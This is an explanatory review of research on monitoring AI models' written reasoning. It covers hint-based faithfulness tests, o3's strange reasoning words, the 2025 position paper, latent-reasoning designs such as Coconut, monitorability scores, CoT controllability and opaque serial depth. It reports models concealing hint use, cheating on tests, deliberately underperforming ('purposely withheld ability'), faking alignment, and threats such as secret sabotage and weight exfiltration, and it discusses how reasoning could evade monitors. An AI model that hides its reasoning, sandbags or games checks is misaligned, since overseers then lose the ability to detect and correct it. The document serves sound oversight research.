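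METR expected monitoring written reasoning to help more with misbehaviour that takes planning, such as sabotaging a project in secret, than with simple influences, such as an applicant's sex affecting how a model reviews a CV. Overseers may sometimes be able to make misbehaviour harder, so that a model is more likely to need written reasoning to carry it out. For example, a model might be able to lie without any written reasoning, but if overseers question two copies of it separately, both have to tell the same lie.

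But using a clue was only a stand-in for dangerous behaviour, and a model trying to deceive its developers may reason less openly than one told in its prompt to use a clue.

### What the hint test leaves out

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava criticized the use of hint tests to measure faithfulness. A hint test they ran on three small open models marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful in every setting. They argued that many of these chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful, and supported this with two further experiments.

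In the first experiment, the researchers had each model write 128 responses to a question and kept those in which the hint had changed the answer. They then estimated the chance that at least one of several such responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses. For the other two small models, the chance stayed below 50%. Responses seldom mentioned hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, however many the researchers sampled.

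Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a model may use a hint every time but mention it only sometimes. This interpretation is reasonable, but an overseer normally has only one chain of thought to read. The result would be more useful in an investigation, where someone could rerun the model many times on a suspicious question.

The second experiment looked at how a hint affects the answer. Let x be the original question and x<sub>h</sub> the question with a hint, and let c and c<sub>h</sub> be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions:

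Direct effect = p(x<sub>h</sub>, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, c<sub>h</sub>) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from leaving the hint out but replacing the reasoning with what the model wrote when it saw the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts at 10%. If adding only the hint raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If replacing only the reasoning raises it from the same 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

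With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The models' reasoning passed on some of the hint's influence even when it didn't mention the hint, so it was more than a justification added after they had settled on an answer.

This supports the complaint that hint tests overcount unfaithfulness, but it doesn't show that the reasoning reliably explains why the model gave its answer. In the earlier oil spill example, GPT-3.5 reversed its argument to fit a biased prompt. An argument like that could easily affect the answer indirectly, but it would still mislead anyone who read it.

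Only 36% of the chains that the study's automatic judge marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and the judge found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. The researchers repeated part of their analysis using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) criticise hint tests because researchers often examine only the cases where a cue changes the answer, and so lose information about the rest.

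The rate at which models acknowledge hints also differs greatly between studies. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced, from 12 open reasoning models. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with about 33% for the final answer. In 11.8% of cases, neither did. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because the models and hints were different, but they give reason to doubt that Anthropic's 25% and 39% are typical of reasoning models. They also show that an overseer who read only the answers would miss much of the hints' influence.

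### From a complete account to a useful one

Baker's group had already proposed measuring the monitorability of chains of thought instead of their faithfulness. Nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, but researchers can often check what a model did, for example whether it edited the tests.

They redefined faithfulness to match, calling a chain of thought faithful with respect to some property of the model's behaviour if it contains all the information needed to predict that property. In their example, a model decides that Sally is better qualified than Tim but recommends Tim because it doesn't want to hire a woman. The monitor has to determine whether the decision was sexist. It will fail if the reasoning leaves out the prejudice, or states it in French when the monitor reads only English. The reasoning can leave out anything the monitor doesn't need to make that judgement.

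A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it didn't cause the model's decision. If a model made its decision before writing anything and then accurately reported why, the report would look unfaithful under the 2023 tests by Lanham and her colleagues, but it would be just as informative as reasoning that had caused the decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* shows that misleading reasoning can still help a monitor. The paper examined solutions in which models had used an illogical shortcut without acknowledging it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own solutions in a separate conversation, it found an illogical step in all 13 that people had confirmed as flawed. But it also wrongly flagged 40 others, so a person would have had to sort through the results.

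The new standard is easier to meet than Lanham's original one, which required confidence that overseers would detect any reasoning they disapproved of. It is also easier to test, because researchers can measure how often a monitor catches a specific kind of misbehaviour. But they have to choose the misbehaviour in advance, and a monitor that catches 95% of the cases involving two programming tricks may do much worse at detecting sabotage.

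### Strange words

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a paper with OpenAI that included excerpts from o3's raw reasoning. Some were illegible in a stranger way than the French example. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one that reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In other passages, o3 used ordinary words in slightly unusual ways, such as "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning.

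These odd words recurred in o3's reasoning. In *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, an online debate about such reasoning, one participant cites the paper's finding that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common when o3 was answering science questions than in the tests for deception, which is some evidence that it didn't use them mainly to hide something.

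1a3orn suggests that the words might be an efficient shorthand, a way for the model to break out of a repetitive line of thought, or accidents that training reinforced. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, for example, every token in a successful response gets the same credit, so a model that happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning may learn to do both. One way to test this is to remove the words. The model should do much worse if they are a working shorthand, and about the same if they are accidents.

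In October 2025, Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported similar problems in models from other developers. On its scale, where higher scores mean less readable reasoning, R1-Zero scored 4.59, R1 scored 4.30 and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 3.78. Shortly before publication, Jose wrote that the meaning of the odd words probably didn't contribute to the reasoning. He thought the words might still help a little, perhaps by giving the model extra forward passes.

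Others doubted the result for R1. One participant in the debate had used DeepSeek's models extensively and found their reasoning much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Emmons and colleagues, also writing in October, gave R1 an average legibility score of 99.2% on hard problems, though it occasionally switched to Chinese. They checked that their automatic grader could recognise strange writing by having a model rewrite clear reasoning in several unreadable styles, including one based on the excerpts in the Apollo paper. But they graded only correct solutions, so they would have missed any reasoning that became unreadable before reaching a wrong answer.

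Everyone in the debate accepted that o3's reasoning was odd, but they disagreed about why. A researcher who had worked on the Apollo paper said that most of the repetition seemed to come from safety training, which OpenAI applied after training the model to solve problems. Before the safety training, the reasoning had drifted from ordinary English but rarely got stuck in loops. Another participant replied that even this earlier reasoning was harder to read than that of other companies' models, some of which were more capable, so strong reinforcement learning does not have to produce such text.

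Evidence from later OpenAI models was inconclusive. One participant noted that non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 model, compared with 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, which made them more like R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese than o3's repetitions.

Readable reasoning isn't always a good sign either. Claude's chains of thought were unusually clear, but a participant reported that Anthropic had said it applied rewards directly to the reasoning of models before Claude 4.5. Baker's experiment is a reason to be wary of this, because the penalised model's reasoning was perfectly readable, yet the monitor could learn almost nothing from it about the model's cheating.

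Some of o3's strangest passages were revealing. In one, the model repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times before writing that it was going insane and should step back. It then wrote that it had "purposely withheld ability" in a test. A monitor looking for deliberate underperformance could have flagged that sentence without understanding the rest.

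## The 2025 joint position paper and the case for keeping reasoning visible

By mid-2025, OpenAI had read a model's reasoning and caught it cheating, but had also found that training could make such reasoning useless as evidence. In July, Korbak and colleagues published a position paper urging AI developers to keep oversight through written reasoning possible. Its 41 authors included staff of the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as well as researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. Four other experts endorsed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind any company.

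The joint position paper presented readable reasoning as a stroke of luck that might not last. In his November talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected AI agents to reason in long lists of numbers. Overseers would then have had only the agents' behaviour to examine.

### Necessity and propensity

The paper gives two reasons to expect written reasoning to reveal misbehaviour. One is necessity, meaning that some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning. The other is propensity, a model's tendency to write down what it is doing even when it doesn't need to.

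According to the argument from necessity, a model would probably need long planning to cause the worst harms, such as secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer. A Transformer has to use its text as working memory for such planning, so part of the plan should appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues combine this argument with the claim that people can by default understand the text, and call the combination the externalized reasoning property.

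The evidence for propensity consists of cases in which models stated what they were doing. They wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage", or explained that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website. Researchers have also learned from written reasoning that a model was only pretending to share its developers' goals, or that a test was faulty. But according to the paper, nobody knows how many of these models needed to write out their reasoning and how many only tended to.

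The difference matters because a model could lose the habit if it learned that someone reads its reasoning, or if a length penalty trained it to skip steps. Korbak reported that models often failed to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to, which is reassuring about 2025 models but not necessarily about later ones.

Here is roughly how the two arguments apply to different kinds of misbehaviour:

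| Misbehaviour | Does the model need to write? | What a monitor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging a long project | Probably | Parts of the plan, if the text is still readable |
| Editing a test so that bad code passes | No | Often an open admission, out of habit |
| Marking down a job applicant because of her sex | No | Often nothing |
| Deleting important records with one command | No | Possibly nothing |

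The last row may become more important. As people give AI agents access to more valuable systems, an agent will need less planning to do serious damage. Models may also learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, and the argument from necessity would then cover fewer tasks. Even on the tasks it still covers, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, as in the diagnoses that never mentioned the patient's sex.

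### What one pass can compute

The claim that hard tasks require written steps has mathematical support. One example is tracking the order of five cups through a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person can go through the list one instruction at a time, remembering only the current order. A Transformer that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of the whole list in a fixed number of layers. It could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but a longer list takes more rounds and the model can't add layers.

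Li and colleagues trained small Transformers on a version of this problem. Without written steps, the models usually scored about 20%, no better than picking one of the five positions at random. Models that wrote down the order after each rearrangement could solve it.

Theorists compare Transformers with circuits to show that this limit comes from the design and not from a failure of training. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each combine some bits into one, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of fixed depth can do anything a Transformer does in one pass, if a single gate can check how many of its inputs are 1. They assumed that the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. Theorists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC<sup>0</sup>.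 They widely believe that the cups problem lies outside this class, but they have not proved it.

The limit comes from processing all the tokens in parallel, which also makes Transformers practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, found the same limit in school mathematics, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. If the common belief about TC<sup>0</sup> is right, a model of fixed depth can't evaluate expressions of every length without writing out steps, unless it grows impractically large. A five-layer model of fixed size can evaluate them all if it writes out one operation at a time, and four layers are enough to solve sets of linear equations step by step. A full solution can therefore be easier for a Transformer to produce than the answer alone.

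### How many written steps it takes

The benefit depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for several rates of growth:

| Growth in written steps | Rough number for 1,000 input tokens | What a Transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
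| Logarithmic | 10 | At most slightly more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Also any problem that takes one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial | Depends on the polynomial | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and nothing else |

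Li and colleagues explain why a few steps add little. If each step is a 0 or a 1, ten steps can produce only 1,024 different texts. A wide circuit can try all of them at once and keep the consistent one, so it doesn't need more depth. With a thousand steps, there are far too many texts for this to work.

These results concern inputs of unlimited length, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a Transformer may solve short versions of the same problems in one pass. The proofs about what written steps add show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and some of the proofs use slightly modified Transformers. So the theory shows that a model must write out steps once these problems get long enough, but not how hard a task has to be before a model such as GPT-5.5 needs to. Finding that threshold takes measurements such as Ward and colleagues' estimate of about three minutes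 of human work.

### Text that works and text that people can read

The theory also does not guarantee that anyone will understand what the model writes. In Li and colleagues' proof, the Transformer imitates a circuit one gate at a time, and each token it writes is the output of one gate. The text contains everything the computation needs, but a reader without a diagram of the circuit would see only a string of 0s and 1s. The model in Feng and colleagues' proof writes ordinary mathematics that a reader could check. Both models get the right answer, and the theorems give no reason to expect readable text over unreadable text.

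Korbak and colleagues accept this, and base their claim about readability on the habits models pick up from human text, as Roger did with his hypotheses in 2023. It is reasonable to rely on those habits in current models, but they don't prove the claim.

### Four threats

The first threat the paper describes is that more reinforcement learning on outcomes will make models' written reasoning drift from ordinary English. Before reasoning models, people had written or rated nearly all the data that shaped a model's behaviour. Two months after the paper, Apollo Research published strange words from o3's reasoning that fit this concern, although Korbak said it was unclear how much such words hinder monitoring.

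Developers can also put direct pressure on the reasoning by rewarding it for being short, following a certain style or avoiding offensive content. Baker's experiment with penalizing suspicious thoughts is the clearest warning against this, but such pressure doesn't always make the text less useful. DeepSeek's reward for using one language made R1's reasoning easier to read. Korbak and colleagues therefore don't call for a ban on process supervision, which they think might teach models to reason more safely and let people supervise work whose results are hard to judge.

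Indirect pressure is harder to avoid, because a developer could follow a strict rule against scoring the chain of thought and still affect it in two ways. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that please people may also change how it reasons. Ratings from people who can see the reasoning may also affect the reasoning, as Baker's group had warned.

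The last threat, which Korbak called probably the most worrying, is a new architecture. Training pressure changes what a model writes, but an architecture change could let it reason without writing at all. The paper cites two experimental designs that move in this direction.

### Coconut: thoughts that never become words

An ordinary model uses the vector (a list of numbers) from its top layer only to choose the next token. The next pass receives that token but not the vector, so most of the information in the vector is lost.

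Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without choosing a token at each step. Coconut feeds the model's top-layer vector, which they call a continuous thought, straight back into the bottom layer as the next input. After a set number of continuous thoughts, the model switches back to words and gives its answer.

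The model learns this in stages:

1. It trains on questions with ordinary written solutions.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with one or two continuous thoughts, and train the model to predict the rest of the text.
3. They replace the second step, then the third, and continue until no written reasoning remains.

The training optimizes the vectors only to help the model predict what comes next, not to encode the deleted sentences. Without the stages, the method did no better than having the model answer directly.

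The group tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. ProsQA is their own set of logic puzzles about invented categories, such as yumpuses and lempuses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's staged training, but without continuous thoughts | 21.6 | 95.5 |

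Coconut's large apparent lead over written reasoning on the logic puzzles came almost entirely from the staged training, as the last row shows. The continuous thoughts made a clear difference in maths, but they still did worse there than written reasoning.

Hao and colleagues also looked at what the vectors contained. In one puzzle, they made the model switch back to words after one continuous thought. It spread its probability over four possible next steps and gave the most, 0.33, to "lempus". After two continuous thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which it could reach only if it had kept a different first step open. A written chain of thought would normally name one option and continue from there. With Coconut, an overseer might never learn which other options the model had considered.

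The vectors were partly readable. When the group translated the first one in a maths problem into its most likely tokens, these often matched numbers needed in the calculation. But the model was small and had learned its continuous thoughts from simple written solutions. In February 2026, *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reproduced Coconut on models of up to four billion parameters, still far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

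### Recurrent depth: the same layers again and again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, kept the written tokens but let the model do more work before each one. Their model has only eight layers, and produces a token like this:

1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into vectors.
2. A block of four layers combines these vectors with a random starting state to compute a new state.
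3. The same four layers run again on the new state and the original vectors, and repeat this as many times as the user chooses.
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

With r loops, the text passes through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work with different amounts of computation.

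The model has 3.5 billion parameters. With 32 loops, it solved 34.8% of GSM8K problems under strict marking, and with one loop it solved none. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had mostly trained with far more than one loop. The group also trained a matching model that always ran the block once. At the same point in training, that model solved 1.8% of the problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. Both had worked examples in their prompts and could write out their steps, so the loops added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

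Developers have reason to like this design because it needs no special collection of worked solutions and uses less memory than a very long chain of thought. Geiping and colleagues also hope it can capture thinking that is hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

For an overseer, recurrent depth is a less drastic change than Coconut. If the number of loops is fixed, the model is still a Transformer of fixed depth, so it still has to write out its reasoning when a problem is long enough, although the loops raise the difficulty at which that happens. In Coconut, every continuous thought adds another full pass, so the hidden computation can keep growing without producing any text. Researchers later developed opaque serial depth to compare how much serial computation different designs can hide, and the question of architecture came up again with GPT-6 Astra.

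### What the paper asks of developers

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that adopts a design with hidden reasoning could explain why in the system card. Korbak and colleagues would also accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in a model's alignment.

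The paper makes no recommendation about whether to show the reasoning to users. Users might report problems they see in it, but showing it to them might also add to the pressure to tidy it up. The paper also warns against treating a harmless-looking chain of thought as strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning, and it recommends monitoring only in addition to other safety research.

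These are modest requests, and they leave a developer free to accept almost any loss of monitorability it can justify. The paper doesn't specify how well a monitor must perform before people can rely on it, and that would depend on the use. A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be worthwhile if the model can easily try again. Korbak noted that by November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all discussing monitorability in their system cards.

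In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include those three companies, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It repeats the call for tests and asks developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature. They might, for instance, reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief also favors not training reasoning to "look nice", but it does not recommend that developers publish the reasoning.

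The Frontier Model Forum's brief goes further than the position paper on architecture. The Forum says developers should prefer designs that need written text for long reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight. But it recommends this only "all else equal", and adds that other considerations may override it. All else will seldom be equal, because developers would adopt hidden reasoning to make a model better or cheaper.

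### The case for looking inside

Other researchers think it would be wiser to put more effort into understanding models' internal states. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, argued this after a July 2026 workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring. Some participants wanted models to put as much of their computation as possible into text, and a few favoured banning recurrent architectures. Potts replied that a model already does a great deal of computation while reading the question, and more with every token it writes. Text can't record all of it, so overseers will need other tools whatever architecture developers choose.

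He also doubted that developers would protect readable reasoning if it held back their models, since they had adopted it to improve performance. He was surprised that participants took comfort in current models being bad at hiding their reasoning, even though the same people expected rapid progress in everything else.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out a related limit, that a chain of thought can help explain only a system that actually reasons through it. Developers could train a model with hidden reasoning to describe its thoughts in words, but someone would then have to check those descriptions against its internal states, which readable reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary.

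Both sides want more interpretability research, and they disagree mainly about how much to rely on written reasoning in the meantime. Korbak and colleagues say interpretability needs further breakthroughs before developers can rely on it to oversee AI agents. Potts considers chain-of-thought monitoring useful today and isn't confident that existing interpretability methods will be enough. A developer that switched to hidden reasoning now would therefore give up an imperfect but working tool before anyone has a replacement. Still, Potts is right that a preference for readable designs is a weak safeguard, because it may last only as long as those designs remain competitive.

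## Measuring how far reasoning can be monitored, December 2025 to summer 2026

Five months after the joint position paper asked developers to build tests of monitorability and publish the results, OpenAI did so. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises "Monitoring Monitorability", a paper by Guan and colleagues, including Baker and Huizinga from the earlier work on cheating. Until then, most groups had designed their own tests, so readers could rarely compare results across groups.

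A monitorability score depends on both the model that writes the reasoning and the monitor that reads it, so researchers comparing two models have to use the same monitor for both.

They also need to know what each model actually did. Guan's group put together 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, that establish this in three ways:

| Kind of test | How researchers know what happened | What the monitor has to work out |
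|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and see whether its answer changes | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | They choose a problem with few possible solutions, which experts have listed | Which solution the model used, such as which theorem |
| Outcome property | They check the result directly | Whether the result has some property, such as passing the tests by cheating |

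The intervention tests build on the biased questions and hints used by Turpin, Chua and Chen's groups. Process tests are useful because they work even when a model behaves perfectly, whereas tests that rely on catching misbehaviour have less to measure as models become better behaved. But nobody yet knows whether a monitor that can identify which theorem a model used would also detect a plan to deceive someone.

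### A score for a monitor and a model

A monitor can miss something or raise a false alarm. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that it flags, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. Guan's group combined them in a metric called g-mean², the square of their geometric mean. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, this is just their product:

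g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything catches every bad case but scores 0, because it also flags every harmless one. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, although it would be right 99% of the time if only 1% of cases were bad. Deciding each case by coin flip scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Let p<sub>1</sub> be how often the model gives that answer with the hint, and p<sub>0</sub> how often it does so without it. *Value Leakage* (2026) writes the correction like this:

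q = (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / p<sub>1</sub>

Adjusted TPR = min(1, TPR / q)

Here q is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives the hinted answer to 20 of them without a hint and 50 with one. The hint caused at least 30 of the 50, so q is 0.6. If the monitor flags 27 of the 50, its unadjusted TPR is 0.54 and its adjusted TPR is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9. Suppose it also flags 5 of the 50 questions on which the model resisted the hint, which gives a TNR of 0.9. The score is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (Some versions also count false alarms on questions without a hint.)

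The adjusted rate can overstate what the monitor catches, because it assumes that all 27 flags landed on the 30 answers that the hint caused. In the worst case, 20 of the flags landed on answers the model would have given anyway, and the monitor caught only 7 of the 30. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows formally that the adjusted rate is an upper limit on what the monitor catches. It suggests also calculating the score with the lower limit, to check whether an apparent improvement remains.

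Combining two rates into one score, such as g-mean², can also hide a difference between them. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared implicit nudges with explicit instructions to act on a nudge. In three settings, the monitor's detection rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher with the explicit instructions, but g-mean² was only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 higher because the monitor also flagged models that mentioned the instruction in their reasoning but declined to follow it. In two of the settings, the monitor caught few of the implicit influences because they rarely appeared in the reasoning.

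### Longer reasoning, more training, larger models

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, a monitor given the reasoning did much better than one given only actions and answers. The clearest exception was Scruples, a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

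Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Asking a model follow-up questions about its work, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", also helped. The reasoning a model wrote before replying gave the monitor more information than its reply to the user. OpenAI called these results preliminary.

The second finding was that monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then stayed roughly level. Many people had expected reinforcement learning to erode it. The result is reassuring about the amount of training that OpenAI was using in 2025, but two runs are weak evidence about much larger ones.

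The third finding was that a small model reasoning at length could roughly match a large one reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To test whether this affects monitoring, the group trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and let each one reason at several lengths.

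A developer could therefore choose the smaller model and pay for more tokens, but would usually give up a little capability compared with spending the same computation on longer reasoning from the large model. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax, a term it took from Baker's group. Users might also wait longer for an answer. The size of the tax is uncertain because the comparison used only one training run per model and the medium-sized model did not fit the pattern.

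If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, training a model to reason briefly should make it harder to monitor. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models, using three kinds of training that favour shorter reasoning. The monitor had to detect when a model's answer was swayed by a user's preferences or by a misleading sentence in a medical question, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer".

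Compressing a model's reasoning mostly preserved its monitorability, except when the compression was very heavy. An explanation of a diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, but one sentence is enough to disclose that a suggestion influenced the model. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's. Length is a poor guide to monitorability when comparing different models, because some with longer reasoning were much harder to monitor than others with shorter reasoning.

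### Can a model steer its own reasoning?

These scores come from models that, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to mislead a monitor. A model that could control its reasoning might pass every test and still hide its plans. In March 2026, researchers from OpenAI and three universities published CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure this ability, which they called CoT controllability. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to reason only in lowercase or to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question.

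OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models. No current frontier model followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI may not have counted as current because it was a year old by then. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

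The models usually understood the task. After being told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", then used the word four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four points.

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten while one version of OLMo 3, a small open model, was trained with reinforcement learning on maths, perhaps because such training rewards the answer and does not reward following instructions about the reasoning. The researchers did not know why control was so low.

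OpenAI saw the low scores as good news. A model that can't keep one word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to keep out a complicated plan, especially in a long task. The argument also suggests that reinforcement learning may make deliberate concealment harder, though people had worried that it could make reasoning drift.

But the tasks only approximate the real danger, because the researchers gave models arbitrary instructions, whereas a model pursuing a forbidden aim would have its own reason to hide it. They also did not test whether fine-tuning could teach models to control their written reasoning. And a model can leave something out without having that control. Chen's group had trained a model that almost never mentioned the hints it was exploiting, although nobody had asked it to hide them. Low controllability is evidence against deliberate concealment, but it has little bearing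 on whether a model leaves out reasons unintentionally.

### Counting the steps between words

The argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing depends on how much the model can compute between one piece of readable text and the next. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a way to measure this amount in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

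To measure opaque serial depth, researchers break a model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. For example, adding four numbers takes two rounds, one to add two pairs and one to add their sums. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such chain that contains no readable text, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that performs the same computation.

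Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Dependent operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

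For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the same method gives depths from 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are upper limits, since a shallower circuit might exist. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model and 20 to that of the largest.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version in September 2026, with an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

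Depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log<sub>2</sub> width⌉ + ⌈log<sub>2</sub> text length⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up, and width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 12 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. The depth stays the same however many pages the model writes, because every token is readable. If the model instead took 100 steps of latent reasoning, as in Coconut, the depth would be 100 times as large, or 492,000. Redwood found no open model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000.

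The measurement depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this partly to judgement, but researchers at Redwood wanted a rule that developers could apply before training. Their paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), counts text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and nobody has since added outputs without such meaning or changed the model to treat the text as another kind of data. The sum of several tokens fails this test because nothing like it exists in ordinary language.

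Reinforcement learning makes no difference under this rule, even if it turns the reasoning into gibberish. The strangest passages from o3 would still count as readable. Redwood accepts this because the measure is meant to detect changes of architecture, and recommends tracking depth alongside monitorability and no-CoT capability. The measure can also give a misleadingly high figure, as it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of long chains of trivial operations. Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition.

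No-CoT tests measure what a model does without writing, within the bounds set by its depth. Getting from GPT-5.5's limit of about three minutes to three hours would take almost six doublings, or about six years if the limit doubles yearly, as Ward and colleagues estimated. Given their margin of error, it could take anywhere from under three years to about eleven.

The depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one. If that is right, models have been learning to do more within a similar number of steps. A developer's models could come to need written reasoning for fewer tasks even if their architecture stayed the same.

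### Into system cards and daily use

In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting both monitorability and controllability in its system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking's controllability was 0.3% for reasoning 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking's monitorability was somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking's and slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking's.

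Most of the decline from GPT-5 Thinking came from two tests, and OpenAI blamed much of it on the tests themselves. In one, the hint took the form of a memory. The model often mentioned the hint and appeared to use it, and the monitor flagged this. But a separate grader found no bias in the final answer, so the flag counted as a false alarm. In the other test, which was about scheming, the monitor checked for anything suspicious while the grader checked for one particular failure.

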